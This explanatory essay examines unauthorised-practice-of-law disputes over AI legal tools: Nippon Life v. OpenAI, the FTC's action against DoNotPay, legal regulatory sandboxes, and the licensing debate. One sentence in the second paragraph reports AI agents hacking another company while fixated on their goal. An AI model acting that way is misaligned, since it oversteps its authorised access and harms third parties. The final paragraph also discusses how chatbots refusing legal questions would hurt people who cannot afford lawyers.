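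In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that a chatbot can't practise law because it isn't a person and doesn't use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were any good. It also argued that a program that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require.

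Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. It said that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that Nippon later pointed to OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, and Nippon considers that description hard to reconcile with a model that only predicts words.

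Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that ChatGPT gives legal advice. The two positions are compatible on the question of intent, though, because something can be useful without having any intent, as a form book is. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre wanted to undo the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT, which also weakens the claim that OpenAI induced the breach. The complaint alleges that she fired her lawyers as a result of using ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT told her to. Software that scans chats for abuse also wouldn't necessarily alert anyone at OpenAI to her settlement.

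The licensing claim looks stronger, at least by the reasoning in *Reynoso*. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT chose the legal rule, applied it to one person's facts and wrote the argument, which is more than the bankruptcy software did. But OpenAI can say that it never advertised ChatGPT as a lawyer and that users agree not to treat its answers as professional advice. Nippon alleges that OpenAI banned tailored legal advice only in October 2025, after most of these filings. Nippon may also have sued under the wrong law. It used an Illinois statute about unlicensed persons, but Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services.

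The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. If Nippon wins on licensing, the chatbot that Dela Torre used against it will have broken a rule meant to protect her. She lost her lawyers and the court denied her motion, but she is not asking for anything in this lawsuit.

### Rules about what the tool claims to be

US regulators have had more success with advertising law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceiving customers in September 2024 and made a settlement final in early 2025. According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check it. DoNotPay settled without admitting this, so it remains an allegation. The company had to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023,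 and stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

The DoNotPay order directly addresses the lack of testing, which the licensing cases never did. Laughrey could rule on LegalZoom without knowing how often its wills were wrong. Under the order, DoNotPay must do some testing before it can repeat its old claim. However, a company can also comply by making more modest claims and testing nothing, and people ask ChatGPT legal questions even though it isn't advertised as a lawyer.

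A New York bill may have a similar limit, but descriptions of it differ. It would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, an article on the site Legal.io. Bloomberg Government describes it as a ban on giving any legal advice. The first version would hardly affect a chatbot that tells every user it isn't a lawyer, while the second would stop it from answering a tenant's question about an eviction notice. Legislators were still considering the bill in March 2026.

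### Services that regulators let in under supervision

In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved businesses could offer legal services that the ordinary rules forbid. Businesses had to report regularly on their services and complaints. The court's office looked for three harms: a customer got a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failed to use their legal rights through ignorance or bad advice, or bought a legal service they didn't need.

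Those definitions are sensible and match what can go wrong much more closely than Missouri's question of who filled in the form. The office's reports show roughly one harm-related complaint for every several thousand services. In *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), a Stanford team led by David Freeman Engstrom likewise found little sign of harm to consumers in Utah or Arizona. It also found that lawyers still did much of the work at the approved businesses, so the results are only weak evidence about software working alone. The Utah court has since narrowed the trial to businesses that can show they will reach people the ordinary legal market serves badly.

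Since 2021, Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own all or part of a licensed legal business, known as an alternative business structure. Each firm needs a compliance lawyer who answers for its conduct, and licensed people still have to provide the legal services. A firm can therefore raise money from investors to build an AI tool, but the tool can't serve clients on its own. In the terms used for other services, the Arizona model is hybrid.

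England has gone furthest in letting AI draft legal documents while keeping a professional responsible. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The process starts with a reminder letter, which costs a few pounds.

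Its safeguards address some known weaknesses of AI tools. The system is not allowed to suggest case law, which removes the usual source of invented citations. It takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other law firms. At the launch, Young said he was checking every output himself and planned to check only a sample later.

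Sampling works well for errors that recur across many letters. Suppose the system sends 1,000 letters, 5% of them contain the same fault in calculating interest, and a solicitor reads 100 chosen at random. The chance that the solicitor sees no faulty letter is about 0.45%, and once the fault is found, one correction fixes it for everyone. But if a single letter names the wrong debtor, there is a 90% chance that no solicitor reads it. The client might notice the mistake, since a business usually knows who owes it money, and the person wrongly named has good reason to object.

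That makes debt recovery an unusually safe service to start with. The sums are small, most of the facts are in an invoice, and there is an opponent who can challenge mistakes. A firm that wrote wills under the same rules would have none of those advantages, so its solicitors' checks would matter much more.

### Why few complaints don't mean few errors

Companies have long cited the lack of complaints as evidence of safety. In Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011), LegalZoom vice president Ken Friedman said there were few legal challenges largely because the service harmed nobody. Supporters of the Texas bill made the same argument, according to the House Research Organization's *HB 1507* (1999), an analysis for Texas legislators. They said there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help legal materials, while complaints against lawyers were common.

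The bill's opponents had a good answer in the same document. A client harmed by a lawyer could go to the courts or the State Bar, but someone harmed by a computer program had no such remedy, and people don't file many complaints when they have nowhere to send them.

Utah gave customers somewhere to complain, but they still had to know that something had gone wrong. If 5% of a service's documents contain a harmful error, customers notice one error in ten, and one in ten of those who notice complain, the regulator receives one complaint for every 2,000 documents. It would receive the same number if only 0.5% of documents contained a harmful error and customers noticed every one, with one in ten still complaining. The regulator therefore can't tell from the complaint rate alone which service makes ten times as many harmful errors.

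Utah's second category of harm is the hardest for a customer to report. A worker who doesn't claim unpaid overtime because a chatbot wrongly told her she wasn't entitled to it doesn't know she has a right to it. In *Reynoso*, a trustee found the errors by examining the forms, and Reynoso's own opinion of the service played no part.

A regulator could get a much better estimate of the error rate by having lawyers review a random sample of finished work without telling them whether a lawyer or a program produced it. This would cost far less than reading everything, and it would show the error rate for lawyers too.

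### For and against requiring a licence

Courts and bar associations usually defend licensing as protection for the public. The Missouri Supreme Court said in 1952 that licensing was meant to protect people from "incompetent or unreliable persons", not to protect lawyers from competition. A licence means that someone has passed an exam before taking clients, and that clients have a named person to sue or report. Opponents of the Texas bill argued that a large publisher's forms might be accurate, but that without licensing anyone could sell completely inaccurate advice.

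Some scholars make a similar case about AI. In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) cites Eran Kahana, a lawyer and adviser to a Stanford group on AI and law, who argues that OpenAI crossed the line because it built a system that had no way to refuse to give legal advice. Kahana doesn't want to exclude every tool, and expects the *Nippon* case to force courts and regulators to define a safe harbor for legal AI. Pierga also cites Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor, who says AI gives people access to the legal system that they would not otherwise have.

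Hadfield, a law professor, strongly criticizes licensing. She had joined LegalZoom's advisory board two months before she wrote about *Janson*, and disclosed this. She objects that Laughrey saw "a clear risk" from incompetent providers without hearing any evidence about the error rates of either LegalZoom or Missouri lawyers. She argues that a legislature would at least have asked how many people never complete a will because a lawyer costs too much. She also notes that Britain lets people without a law licence give legal advice, which she thinks has worked well. The Texas analysis describes a group that wanted to repeal the licensing law altogether because lawyers should not have a monopoly on access to the courts.

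The history of licensing law offers support both for the view that it protects clients and for the view that it protects lawyers' incomes. In the mid-1800s several states let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire opened the profession to every citizen over 21 in 1842. Illinois was stricter, and its Supreme Court explained in 1841 that its rule protected clients from "pretenders". Later that century, according to Kalish, corporations began to do legal work without lawyers, and lawyers faced a much more powerful competitor. Illinois banned corporate law practice in 1917. A rule can do both, so the motive behind it doesn't settle whether clients are better off.

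Price matters more, because a ban on AI advice would fall hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer. A liability rule that led chatbots to refuse legal questions would have the same effect. The number of people who now sue without a lawyer suggests that this group is large. Nippon's proposed injunction would make no exception for them. It also wouldn't help someone in Dela Torre's position, who already had a lawyer and a correct answer but preferred the chatbot's.
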